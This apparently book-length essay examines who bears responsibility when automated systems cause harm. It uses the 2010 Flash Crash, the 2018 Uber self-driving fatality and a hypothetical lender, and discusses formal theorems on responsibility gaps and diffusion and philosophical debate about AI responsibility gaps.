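### Who caused the Flash Crash?

Debate continued after the joint report. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange replied that the fund's orders made up less than 9% of E-Mini volume while the algorithm was running, and that the fund sold more than half of its contracts after the price had started to recover. Nanex, a company that sells market data, examined the fund's trades and argued that the algorithm had mostly posted sell orders for buyers to accept instead of pushing the price down. Economists who later studied the E-Mini records, among them the CFTC's former chief economist Andrei Kirilenko, found that the most active high-frequency traders kept to their usual pattern of trading when prices fell, which was not enough to absorb the selling.

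In April 2015, at the request of US authorities, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded E-Minis from his parents' house in west London. He had used a program for *spoofing*, misleading other traders about supply and demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. US authorities alleged that on the day of the crash his program had kept sell orders worth up to US$200 million in the market for over two hours, and that this had contributed to the imbalance. The joint report had not mentioned spoofing.

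Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to wire fraud and spoofing. In 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in prison and a year of home confinement. His plea does not establish that he caused the crash. According to the authorities, he switched the program off a few minutes before the steepest part of the fall, and he had used it on many other days when no such crash occurred. Regulators took no action against the fund company over its selling rule, which broke no law.

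The causal accounts are easier to reconcile than they seem, because the but-for test allows several causes. The crash might not have happened if any one of these had been missing: the fund's order, the high-frequency trading, the firms' automatic pauses, or the nervousness that the Greek debt crisis had already caused that day. None of the parties involved seems to have had a warning comparable to the Australian legal advice of 2014.

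The regulators responded mainly with *circuit breakers*, rules that halt trading after a large price movement. From June 2010, every US exchange paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. In 2013 regulators replaced this rule with price bands that move with the market and block trades outside them. They also lowered the thresholds for halting the whole market to S&P 500 falls of 7%, 13% and 20%. The 7% rule halted trading four times in March 2020.

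However, a circuit breaker for a single share is also a local rule. On the turbulent morning of 24 August 2015, the new bands triggered nearly 1,300 pauses in 471 shares and funds. Traders struggled to value a fund that held hundreds of shares when some of those shares were not trading, and several large funds briefly sold for far less than the shares they held were worth.

### The Uber test car

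On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crossing. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving system. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

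| Seconds before impact | What the software classified Herzberg as | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
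| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it kept treating her as something that had just appeared, even though she was steadily crossing the road. It also wasn't programmed to assume that people might cross the road away from a crossing. It could predict this from a pedestrian's movement, but only if it had continuously classified them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

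With 1.2 seconds left, a rule against false alarms took effect. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than a set limit, the software delayed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. Another rule then allowed hard braking only if it would prevent the collision, not if it would just make it less severe. With 0.2 seconds left, the software sounded an alert and began to plan a gentle slowdown. The car hit her at 39 mph.

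The Volvo's factory emergency brake might have helped, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with the factory system on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it probably overstates how well the brake would have worked, but a track test by the British organisation Thatcham Research gave similar results.

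Each of these rules had a reason, and each relied on the operator to handle whatever it left out, but Vasquez wasn't watching the road. While the car was moving, she had spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, and her phone's account had been streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond.

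Uber had weakened this last safeguard too. Until autumn 2017 it put two people in each car. It then gave both jobs to one person, partly so that it could run more cars. A camera recorded the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the videos, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's. Supervisors had reason to watch them, because the company had caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber also knew that people might cross in the middle of the road and used motorised dummies to train its operators for this, but its software did not account for it.

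### The moral crumple zone

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed by assessing risk inadequately, overseeing its operators poorly and failing to prevent them from becoming complacent. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

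The legal outcomes were much more lopsided. Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme (Fortune, 2019). A county prosecutor, Polk (2019), wrote in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, and gave no reasons. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyers maintained that she had been looking at Uber's messaging program on a work phone while the television programme played on another phone on the passenger seat. They also argued that such a crash was inevitable with only one person in each car.

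The anthropologist Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses this crash as an example of a wider pattern. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who had only limited control over an automated system but absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

Her main cases are older accidents. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators shut off emergency pumps that would have cooled the reactor. The control room had no direct display of the cooling water level, and the reading the operators relied on was misleading, but newspapers blamed human error. In 2009 the crew of Air France Flight 447 mishandled a stall after ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot handed over control. Regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot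 a specified time to take over. By that standard the autopilot had not malfunctioned, which left only the crew to blame.

Elish expects moral crumple zones mostly after sudden, highly publicised accidents in which someone was visibly at the controls. The Therac-25 overdoses were an exception. The harm came to light slowly, after months of inquiries, and the press blamed the computer rather than the technicians, who had no way of seeing that the machine had malfunctioned. Her evidence is a handful of well-known accidents and their coverage, mostly in the American press, so it illustrates the pattern without showing how common it is. She is also writing about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability.

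Vasquez only partly fits the description of a crumple zone. Elish wrote before the NTSB's final report, which ruled out the possibility that Vasquez had been looking at the screen for monitoring the car. She could have braked, she knew the rule about phones, and an attentive person would probably have prevented the death, so blaming her was partly justified. But the NTSB also cited decades of research showing that people are very poor at watching for rare failures in a machine that usually works, and Vasquez had completed that route 73 times. The company should have planned for this kind of lapse. She fits the description less because she was blamed than because the criminal courts blamed no other individual.

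### Control and blame

Blame in these cases did not match control over the rules. Uber and the Australian government could each have changed almost every step of their systems, and the government had written advice that one step was unlawful. Nobody had that much control over the market. Yet Sarao, one trader among hundreds of firms, went to prison for a time, while most of the Australian officials whose breaches came to light faced at most a fine or a demotion.

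The findings differ partly because each body had a different job. Holmes had a mandate to establish who had set up the scheme and how they had dealt with warnings, and she could refer people for prosecution. The staffs of the SEC and CFTC aimed to reconstruct a sequence of trades, and their report described the fund company without naming it. The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Its findings about Uber's management were therefore meant to help prevent future crashes, and prosecutors had to judge for themselves what those findings implied.

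The changes Uber made after the crash are the clearest evidence of how much it had controlled. When it resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, nine months after the crash, it had put a second person back in each car and added a camera system that chimed when the driver looked away. It had also changed its radars' frequency so that the Volvo's emergency brake could stay on. The software now kept an object's history when its classification changed, allowed for people crossing the road anywhere, and no longer waited a second before braking. Uber reran the crash in simulation with a version of the software from September 2018, and the simulated car began to brake more than four seconds before the point of impact.

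## Can a decision process guarantee that exactly one party is responsible?

The investigators of Robodebt, the Flash Crash and the Uber collision had to work out afterwards who was responsible. Logicians and computer scientists have asked whether an organisation could settle this in advance, with a process that makes exactly one party responsible whenever something goes wrong. Under the definition they mostly use, it can, but only if someone has the final say.

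Under *counterfactual responsibility*, a party is responsible for an outcome if, at some point in the process, it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. This is a limited kind of moral responsibility, because it depends on what a party was able to do and not on what it intended. It is also stricter than the but-for test, which takes the other parties' actual choices as given.

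The definition goes back to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who in 1969 discussed the principle that a person is morally responsible for an act "only if he could have done otherwise". Frankfurt thought the principle had counterexamples. The proofs also treat the ability to prevent an outcome as sufficient for responsibility, while under the principle it is only necessary.

### Two factories and a governor

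Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, give the example of two factories beside a river. The fish die only if both factories pollute the river, and both do. Each factory could have saved the fish by not polluting, whatever the other did, so both are responsible. This is *diffusion of responsibility*, in which two or more parties are responsible and each can blame the others.

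A *responsibility gap* is an outcome for which nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. Jiang and Naumov's example is a death-row prisoner who asks for clemency in a US state where a clemency board and the governor must both approve it. The board decides first and refuses, the state executes the prisoner, and a DNA test later shows that the prisoner was innocent. The board could not have guaranteed clemency, because the governor might still have refused, and the governor never had a chance to grant it. Neither is responsible under the definition, and the same gap arises if the governor decides first and refuses.

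The invented lender has both problems. Suppose, for simplicity, that its fraud team and then its credit team judge each application, and a loan needs approval from both. If they approve a swindler, either team could have stopped the loan, so both are responsible. If the fraud team wrongly refuses the courier, it can reply that the credit team might have refused anyway. The credit team never saw the application, so neither team is responsible. Exactly one team is responsible only when the fraud team approves an honest applicant and the credit team then refuses.

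### Elected dictators

Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, examine how a decision process can avoid diffusion entirely. They consider processes in which the parties act in turn and each knows every earlier action, and they include responsibility for good outcomes as well as bad ones. Their main example is the American procedure for passing a law, with Congress treated as a single party.

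| What happens | Result | Who could have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Congress rejects the bill | No law | Congress |
| Congress passes the bill and the president signs it | Law | Congress |
| The president vetoes the bill and Congress overrides the veto | Law | Congress |
| The president vetoes the bill and Congress doesn't override the veto | No law | Congress and the president |

In the last case, the bill would have become law if the president had signed it or if Congress had overridden the veto, so responsibility is diffused. The president is never responsible when a bill becomes law, because Congress could have overridden a veto.

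Naumov and Tao call a party a *dictator* if it can force any of the possible results, whatever the others do. Congress is a dictator in this sense because it can block a bill by rejecting it, or make it law by passing it and overriding any veto. The real Congress needs a two-thirds majority in each house to override a veto, so the model exaggerates its power. In an *elected dictatorship*, every possible course of events includes a point at which some party is a dictator, though not necessarily the same party each time.

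They prove that any process without diffusion must be an elected dictatorship. With only two parties, one must be a dictator from the start. Roughly, the reason is that if an early party could have ruled out a result but didn't, and a later party chose that result when it could have chosen another, then both could have prevented it, so there is diffusion. To avoid this, every result has to stay open until one party chooses among them all.

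With three parties, a process can guarantee that exactly one is responsible without making anyone a dictator from the start. In an invented colonial procedure, the assembly passes a bill and sends it to either the governor or the King. The governor can return it to the assembly for a final vote or pass it on to the King, and whoever has the bill last decides alone.

The converse of the theorem is false. The veto procedure allows diffusion even though it meets the paper's definition of an elected dictatorship. The paper's introduction classifies the procedure differently.

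*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) similarly proves that a yes-or-no process with full information has no responsibility gaps if and only if it is an elected dictatorship. The paper also allows parties to act at the same time. To launch Minuteman II nuclear missiles, for example, the president must give the order and two officers, whose keys are 12 feet apart, must turn them together. If the missiles are launched, each of the three people could have prevented it. If the country is under attack and the president gives no order, nobody could have guaranteed a launch, so nobody is responsible for the failure to respond. The designers presumably cared more about preventing an unwanted launch, which any of the three can veto.

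An organisation concerned only with responsibility for harm can avoid responsibility gaps without a dictator. In the example of the two factories, there is no gap when the fish die, although neither factory is a dictator because neither can kill the fish alone. But two of Jiang and Naumov's lemmas imply that guaranteeing exactly one responsible party still requires someone whose choice determines whether the harm happens.

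They use a dance team of Ann, Bob and Charles to show how much the order of choices matters. The judges disqualify the team unless a woman and a man wear the same colour. If the three choose their costumes separately, nobody can guarantee a match, so there is a responsibility gap. If Ann chooses first, Bob and Charles can each match her, so both are responsible for a failure. If Ann chooses last, she can always match one of the men, so she alone is responsible.

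The lender could copy this by letting one employee make the final decision on every application. Under the formal definition, that employee would be responsible even when cases arrived too fast for them to understand, but Romanchuk and Bondar would see a responsibility vacuum in those cases.

### Secret ballots

A secret majority vote avoids diffusion without a dictator, but only because it never makes anyone responsible, which leaves a gap every time. (The theorem about diffusion doesn't cover this vote, since the voters don't act in turn.) Suppose three of the lender's managers vote on paper on the courier's appeal, and all three reject it. None of them could have saved the appeal, because the other two could always outvote one person. After a 2–1 vote, either manager in the majority could have changed the result given how the others voted, but neither had a vote that would have worked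 whatever the others did, so again nobody is responsible.

In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, Mohsen and Naumov (2026) describe the same kind of ballot on whether to kill a cat. They observe that when all three voters vote to kill it, most people would hold all three responsible.

Voting openly, one after another, doesn't solve the problem either. If the committee rejects the appeal, the verdict depends on the order of the votes.

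| Votes in order | Who could have guaranteed that the appeal succeeded? |
|---|---|
| Reject, reject (the third vote no longer matters) | Nobody |
| Reject, accept, reject | The third manager |
| Accept, reject, reject | The second and third managers |

### Voids and fragments

Braham and van Hees (2018), in *Voids or Fragmentation*, use a weaker definition of responsibility but still conclude that a process guaranteeing exactly one responsible party must have a dictator. They count a person as responsible for an outcome if the person contributed causally to it and had another option that was less likely to contribute. The person need not have been able to guarantee any outcome. Under this definition, all three managers who rejected the appeal would be responsible, since each could have voted to accept it.

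Gaps, which Braham and van Hees call voids, can still occur. Suppose two friends agree to meet but forget to say where. There are two equally likely places, and each friend goes to a different one. Neither had an option with a better chance of meeting, so neither is responsible for the failure to meet.

Different people can also be responsible for different features of the same outcome. Suppose a hiring committee is split equally among Alice, Ben and Charlie, and the chair breaks the tie in favour of Ben. Alice and Ben work on social choice theory, and Charlie is an econometrician. The member who voted for Alice is responsible for the appointment of a social choice theorist, because they helped create the tie when they could have voted for Charlie, but not for the appointment of a man. The reverse is true of the member who voted for Charlie. Only the chair is responsible for every feature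 of the result.

Braham and van Hees prove that if there are at least three possible outcomes, a process that never produces voids or fragmentation must have a dictator. This holds even though their conditions allow several people to share responsibility, as long as they are all responsible for exactly the same features.

Braham and van Hees would rather accept fragmentation than voids, because voids let culpable managers escape blame. But fragmentation requires someone to judge whether the person who voted for Charlie deserves less blame than the chair, and anyone who wants to avoid blame can contest the answer. The theorem proves only that some combination of choices leads to a void or to fragmentation, not how often this happens. It also starts from the assumption that every feature of an outcome is relevant, even whether the new colleague is bald.

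### Checking for gaps

A designer who can't avoid every gap may still want to know whether a particular process has any. In a small system, this is easy to check by drawing a tree of every possible sequence of choices and working backwards from the end, marking the points at which each party could still guarantee a good result. The time this takes grows only moderately with the size of the tree, but the tree grows very fast as parties are added. Twelve parties that each say yes or no once produce 4,096 sequences, and 40 produce about a trillion.

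People usually describe large systems more compactly, by their rules. Jiang and Naumov represent the rules as a logical formula and work out how hard the check is in the worst case. To show that there are no gaps, a checker has to confirm a condition with three layers: for every way of reaching the harm, some party had an action that would have avoided it, whatever the later parties did. Checking for gaps is Π3-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems of this three-layer form.

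A decision process avoids diffusion if, for every way of reaching the harm and whatever any two parties had tried instead, later choices could have defeated at least one of the two attempts. Checking this is Π2-complete. It has two layers because the check must cover every such case and determine whether defeating choices exist in each. Computer scientists believe that no method solves the hardest one-layer problems quickly in every case, and that each extra layer makes the hardest problems harder, so they don't expect an efficient general check for either gaps or diffusion.

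Surprisingly, checking that a process always has exactly one responsible party is easier than checking that it always has at least one. The exactly-one problem is only Π2-complete, because such a process has a rigid form in which one party's choice decides the outcome. These are all worst-case results, so a well-organised system with hundreds of rules might still be quick to check.

### Several responsible parties on purpose

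Diffusion can also be useful. Mohsen and Naumov propose *peer k-oversight*, under which at least k parties are responsible for every harmful outcome. If k is 2, one faulty or malicious AI agent can't cause harm unless another party also fails to prevent it.

Their method finds the smallest number of separate wrong moves that can make the harm certain. If this number is at least k, a designer can divide control of the process among k parties so that each must make one of the wrong moves before the harm can happen, which means each could have prevented it. If it is smaller, no division of control will work. The method is fast relative to the size of a complete map of the process. This doesn't contradict the results about compact rules, because a few lines of rules can describe an enormous map.

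At the lender, approving a swindler takes a wrong move by each team, but wrongly refusing the courier takes only one wrong move. No reassignment of the existing steps can therefore make two parties responsible for every wrong refusal. The lender could make one party responsible by putting a single manager in charge of both steps, but it would lose the independent second check on swindlers. It could instead add an appeals officer who reviews every refusal and can overturn it. The officer could then have prevented every wrong refusal, so the gap disappears.

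### The autonomy threshold

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that highly autonomous AI agents can make it impossible to allocate responsibility properly. They divide responsibility for an outcome into shares and require four axioms to hold:

1. *Attributability.* Only parties that had a causal effect on the outcome get a share.
2. *Foreseeability.* A party's share can't exceed the probability of the outcome, given what the party did and what it knew at the time.
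3. *Non-vacuity.* At least one party's share reaches some minimum size.
4. *Completeness.* The shares add up to 1.

One proposed measure of an AI agent's autonomy multiplies two numbers between 0 and 1. The first is how often the agent acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and the second is how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. An agent that scores 0.8 on the first and 0.9 on the second has an autonomy of 0.72.

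The theorem applies to systems with a feedback cycle that includes at least one person and one AI agent. For example, a doctor may act on a model's advice and then feed new diagnoses back into the model. Let a be the autonomy of the least autonomous AI agent in any such cycle. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that for some outcomes, nobody in the cycle can foresee the result with a probability above 1 − a. If the smallest cycle has n participants, their shares can therefore add up to at most n × (1 − a). This reaches 1 only if a is no higher than the autonomy threshold:

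autonomy threshold = 1 − 1/n

With three participants the threshold is about 0.67. If a is 0.7, each participant can bear at most 0.3, and a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. (Tibebu and Shemtaga call this limit the "Accountability Horizon", but it is unrelated to Cobbe and colleagues' term for supply chains.)

The paper works through a hospital system with an autonomy of 0.175 and a trading system with 0.621, both below the threshold of 0.67. These values are assumed, not measured. Tibebu and Shemtaga also tested 3,000 randomly generated systems and got results that agreed with the theorem, but they calculated the unallocated share in those tests from the theorem's own formula. They describe the tests as a check of internal consistency.

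The result depends heavily on combining the second and fourth axioms, which can conflict even without AI. Suppose a man loads one of a revolver's six chambers, spins the cylinder, fires at someone and kills them. Given what he did and knew, the probability of death was one in six, so the second axiom limits his share of responsibility to a sixth. The fourth requires him to bear all of it, since nobody else was involved. No allocation satisfies both axioms, although the case has no feedback cycle or autonomous agent. Tibebu and Shemtaga maintain that an acceptable allocation always exists below the threshold, but their proof assumes that the parties' probabilities add up to at least 1, and here they total one sixth. The second axiom limits blame according to how likely the harm was, while most people would ask whether the man knew he was taking a serious risk.

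The inference from autonomy to poor foresight is also doubtful. If an outcome is nearly certain whatever the agents do, everyone can foresee it, even if the agents are unpredictable. An inequality in the paper's appendix allows for this by including the outcome's ordinary probability, but the bound in the main proof omits that term.

The theorem doesn't apply to shared liability, because shared liability doesn't limit each party's share. Under joint and several liability, for example, a court can hold each of several parties liable for the whole harm, so the amounts don't have to add up to 1 and nobody's liability is capped at the probability they foresaw. Tibebu and Shemtaga concede much of this. They limit the theorem to responsibility divided among individuals, suggest that assigning it to coalitions might restore full allocation, and accept that the impossibility "dissolves entirely"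 if responsibility requires only that the group as a whole caused the outcome. The theorem still supports a narrower warning that if people can neither predict nor approve what an agent does, a scheme that limits each person's share to what they foresaw may leave much of the responsibility unassigned.

### Is the definition too demanding?

The proofs about gaps and diffusion themselves rely on a questionable definition of responsibility. Suppose the clemency board and the governor decide at the same time, and both refuse. Each refusal alone made the execution certain, yet neither party is responsible under the definition, because each can point to the other's refusal. This reasoning is much like the bureaucrat's excuse that Thompson rejected. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, had already called it "too quick" to conclude that no individual is responsible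 in such cases.

Mohsen and Naumov review several alternatives. Under *seeing-to-it* responsibility, a party is responsible if its own action made the harm certain. Under *best-effort* responsibility, a party is responsible if it passed over an option that would never have been worse at preventing the harm and would sometimes have been better. The three definitions lead to different results when all parties act at once.

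| Case | Counterfactual | Seeing-to-it | Best-effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both factories pollute | Both | Nobody | Both |
| Board and governor both refuse | Nobody | Both | Both |
| All three managers reject the appeal | Nobody | Nobody | All three |

The best-effort verdicts are probably closest to what most people think, but each holds several parties responsible. The definition also makes sense only when everyone acts once and at the same time, which excludes most chains of local rules.

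When parties act in turn, the answer is much simpler under seeing-to-it responsibility. If the harm was avoidable at the start but happened anyway, some choice made it unavoidable. Only the party that made that choice is responsible. As long as every step belongs to some party and nothing is left to chance, this guarantees exactly one responsible party without a dictator. But the result can be unfair. If the fraud team carelessly approves a swindler and the credit team then does the same, only the credit team is responsible, because it acted last.

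Another approach is to blame a party for creating the gap. The clemency board could have supported the petition, and if the governor had then refused it, the governor would have been responsible for the execution. By refusing first, the board left nobody responsible. This makes the board *second-order responsible* under a definition that Mohsen and Naumov credit to Shi.

Counterfactual responsibility can also be too harsh, because a party can have a strategy without knowing it. In an example from Naumov and Tao's paper on gaps, Alice holds a long straw and a short one so that Bob can't tell which is which, and Bob draws one. He could have drawn the other, but it would be odd to blame him for his choice. Where information is limited, Naumov and Tao therefore require that a party also knew which strategy would work. Gap-free processes and elected dictatorships then no longer match exactly,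 and the gap-free processes fall strictly between two versions of elected dictatorship. People who maintain local rules, such as the document vendor's engineer, often don't know which choice would work either.

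## Is anyone morally responsible when no one intended or foresaw the harm?

In this section, "responsible" means morally responsible. The best-known philosophical argument for responsibility gaps is also based on ignorance. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that a gap can open simply because nobody can predict what a machine will do. He had learning machines in mind, but nobody at the lender foresaw the courier's refusal either. In the formal proofs, gaps come instead from who decides and in what order.

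### Matthias's argument

1. People are responsible for a result only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what they did.
2. An ordinary machine comes with a manual, which tells the operator what it will do. The operator is therefore responsible when the machine works as specified, and the manufacturer when it doesn't. A person who burns the house down with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes.
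3. A machine that learns in use changes its own rules. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict or control what it does in a particular case.
4. It is unjust to hold people responsible for what they couldn't control, so nobody is responsible for those cases.
5. Society can't do without such machines, so it can't avoid the gap by banning them.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the missed meeting costs the company a lot of money. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed. Matthias allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he treats that as a separate matter. He also thinks it doesn't help to know that, say, 97% of lifts run close to their best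 performance, because a statistic doesn't rule out an error in any given case.

Andreas Matthias recognized in "The Responsibility Gap" (2004) that harm could already occur without anyone being responsible. In his example, a technician on Earth steers a Mars vehicle through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost. He worried that learning machines would make such cases common.

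### Does the argument work for simple rules?

Matthias contrasts learning machines with programs that people can read line by line. He writes that every error in a readable program is the programmer's, and that the programmer can find and fix it. This assumes one programmer who can see the whole program. The lender's rules have four owners, so they may leave a responsibility gap even though their cutoffs of 0.90 and 8% are fully readable.

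The first premise applies to the lender unchanged, but the third doesn't. Anyone with access to the document, fraud and credit steps could have run a blurred payslip through them and predicted that the courier would be refused. Nobody did, and negligent ignorance doesn't excuse the head of lending. The fifth premise also fails, since the lender could stop using the "unverified" mark tomorrow.

Matthias's argument is stronger for firms with no common organisation. Suppose ten rival lenders each have a rule against new business loans in any district where unemployment exceeds 7%. A factory closure pushes one district above 7%, and all ten stop lending there in the same week. Sound businesses that can't refinance their debts close, which raises unemployment further. The rules are one line long and none of them learns. But each lender knows only its own rule, and no single lender could have replaced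 the missing credit, so nobody had the knowledge or control that the first premise requires.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, agree that a responsibility gap doesn't require a system that learns. Bureaucracies and companies can leave nobody to blame even without computers, though AI makes this worse because it is hard to explain. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, goes further and argues that the gap attributed to new AI systems reduces to the old problems of many hands and collective agency. If that is right, the ten lenders are a central case of the responsibility gap.

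### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that the debate has run several problems together. They distinguish four.

- *Culpability gap.* Something goes wrong, and there is nobody whom it would be fair to blame. This is Matthias's gap.
- *Moral accountability gap.* People can't explain their own part in a decision to those it affects, like a doctor who can't give the reasons for a diagnosis that software suggested.
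- *Public accountability gap.* Citizens can't get an explanation from a public body. When agencies automate, discretion moves from officials whom a claimant could meet to programmers and data analysts, often at private contractors.
- *Active responsibility gap.* The people who build or run a system don't see preventing harm as their job, or lack the ability or motivation to do it.

The lender has at least two of these, whatever one concludes about blame. Its telephone staff can tell the courier only that the estimated risk was too high, and the document engineer may believe that the job ends at catching forgeries.

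Closing one gap can leave the others open. With complete logs, the lender could explain the refusal to the courier, but explaining it afterwards doesn't show that anyone could have foreseen it. A fund for refused applicants would pay the courier but give engineers no reason to look at the next team's model. The active gap probably matters most of the four for systems of local rules. If someone had felt obliged to check how the steps fitted together, the lender would have known how they interacted and couldn't now use ignorance as an excuse.

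### Is a gap anything to worry about?

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, is sceptical about such gaps. He imagines an engineer who deploys a new autonomous vehicle, knowing that she can't predict its behaviour, and makes no effort to reduce the risks. If the vehicle injures bystanders, she is plainly to blame, even though its behaviour was unpredictable. A responsibility gap can therefore arise only where nobody was careless or malicious, and Königs challenges those who believe in gaps to say exactly when that happens.

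Santoni de Sio and Mecacci fear that a responsibility gap would give people less reason to prevent harm, because they could escape blame. Königs replies that only careful people escape blame, so everyone still has a reason to be careful.

Königs sets the problem of many hands aside, though he expects some of his findings to carry over to it. Whether this finding does depends on what counts as taking care. If the fraud team's duty is only to keep its own error rate down, all four teams at the lender may be careful, and none has a reason to test a blurred payslip. If the duty includes finding out what the next team does with its scores, then the fraud team was careless and there is no gap in responsibility. Königs's reassurance holds only if teams have this wider duty, which is easy enough to state inside one company but much harder to state for ten rivals who can't read one another's rules.

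Champagne objects in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* that a responsibility gap nobody minds makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. Königs had partly anticipated this objection, writing that if "gap" means a *problematic* absence of responsibility, then his claim is that there are no gaps. This part of the dispute is therefore largely about how to define "gap".

Simpson and Müller, whose 2016 argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, defend tolerance on other grounds. They argue that society accepts that bridges sometimes collapse even though the engineers took every reasonable precaution. It can accept harm from machines too, provided that the risk is as low as technology allows and no individual bears too much of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this leaves open who sets the standard. Engineers may believe they did all anyone could expect, while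 the public disagrees. Courts have faced the same problem with doctors, and have moved away from letting the profession alone define negligence. At the lender, nobody has set any standard for the process as a whole, so the comparison with bridges fails before the question of who should set it arises.

### Foreseeing the type but not the case

Matthias dismissed statistical knowledge rather quickly. The document vendor can know that some genuine documents will score below 0.90, even though it can't know which courier will send a blurred payslip, or when. Several philosophers think such knowledge is enough to make someone responsible, though they disagree about what that person is responsible for.

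One version still requires fault but traces it to earlier choices. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, hold that there are no responsibility gaps. In their view, either the harm was nobody's fault or the blame is indirect and belongs to people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, explain indirect blame with the example of drunkenness. A drunk person may lack control over what they do, but they could have stayed sober. Likewise, an engineer who can't control a particular output could have tested the system before release.

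They argue that the real danger is a *control gap*, where a machine or organisation can cause harm but lacks the moral control its position calls for. They hold that people have a duty to close such gaps before anything goes wrong. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) similarly proposes replacing the concept of a responsibility gap with two concepts, one for not knowing whom to blame and one for misaligned control.

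In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener describes a kind of responsibility that doesn't require fault but is weaker than blame. Someone is *strictly answerable* for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against harm of that type. His model is the philosopher Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who kills a child through bad luck. The driver did nothing wrong, but it would be appalling for him to shrug and drive on. He owes the parents an account of what happened, some assurance that he took care, and perhaps an apology.

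Kiener argues that with an autonomous lorry, many people might satisfy both conditions, including software engineers, testers, compliance officers and users. There is then an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap, and the difficulty is deciding what to do with it. The same would be true at the lender. The vendor's engineer, the fraud team, the credit team and the head of lending all helped to cause the refusal, and all plausibly had a duty to guard against turning away honest applicants. Each of them would owe the courier an answer, which is more than most refused applicants get, but that responsibility would not oblige anyone to grant the loan.

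Responsibility depends a lot on how broadly one describes the type of harm. Almost everyone in finance has some duty not to add to "hardship", so that description would make too many people responsible. Nobody had thought of "a blurred payslip raising a fraud score that raises an estimate of default", so nobody would be responsible under that one. A sensible description would have told the person what precaution to take. "Marking genuine documents as unverified" does this, since the vendor could have asked for a second photograph. "Withdrawing credit at the same moment as everyone else" might do the same for the ten lenders, because they know that their rivals read the same unemployment figures, even if they don't know the rivals' rules.

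### Floridi's faultless responsibility

One option is to hold everyone involved responsible even if nobody was at fault. *Faultless responsibility* (Floridi, 2016) examines outcomes that are good or bad although the separate acts that produced them were morally neutral. Floridi borrows the idea of back propagation from neural network training, in which an error in the output leads to corrections throughout the network.

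1. Identify the harmful outcome.
2. Identify the whole network of people, organisations and programs that caused it.
3. Treat each of them as fully responsible by default. A party that can show it wasn't involved drops out.
4. Correct the outcome through laws, incentives, codes of conduct or social pressure.
5. Repeat until the outcome is acceptable.

The parties must be able to regulate their own behaviour, interact and learn. Their intentions don't matter. Ideally, everyone knows the arrangement in advance, and knows that everyone else knows it, so that they restrain one another and prevent the harm.

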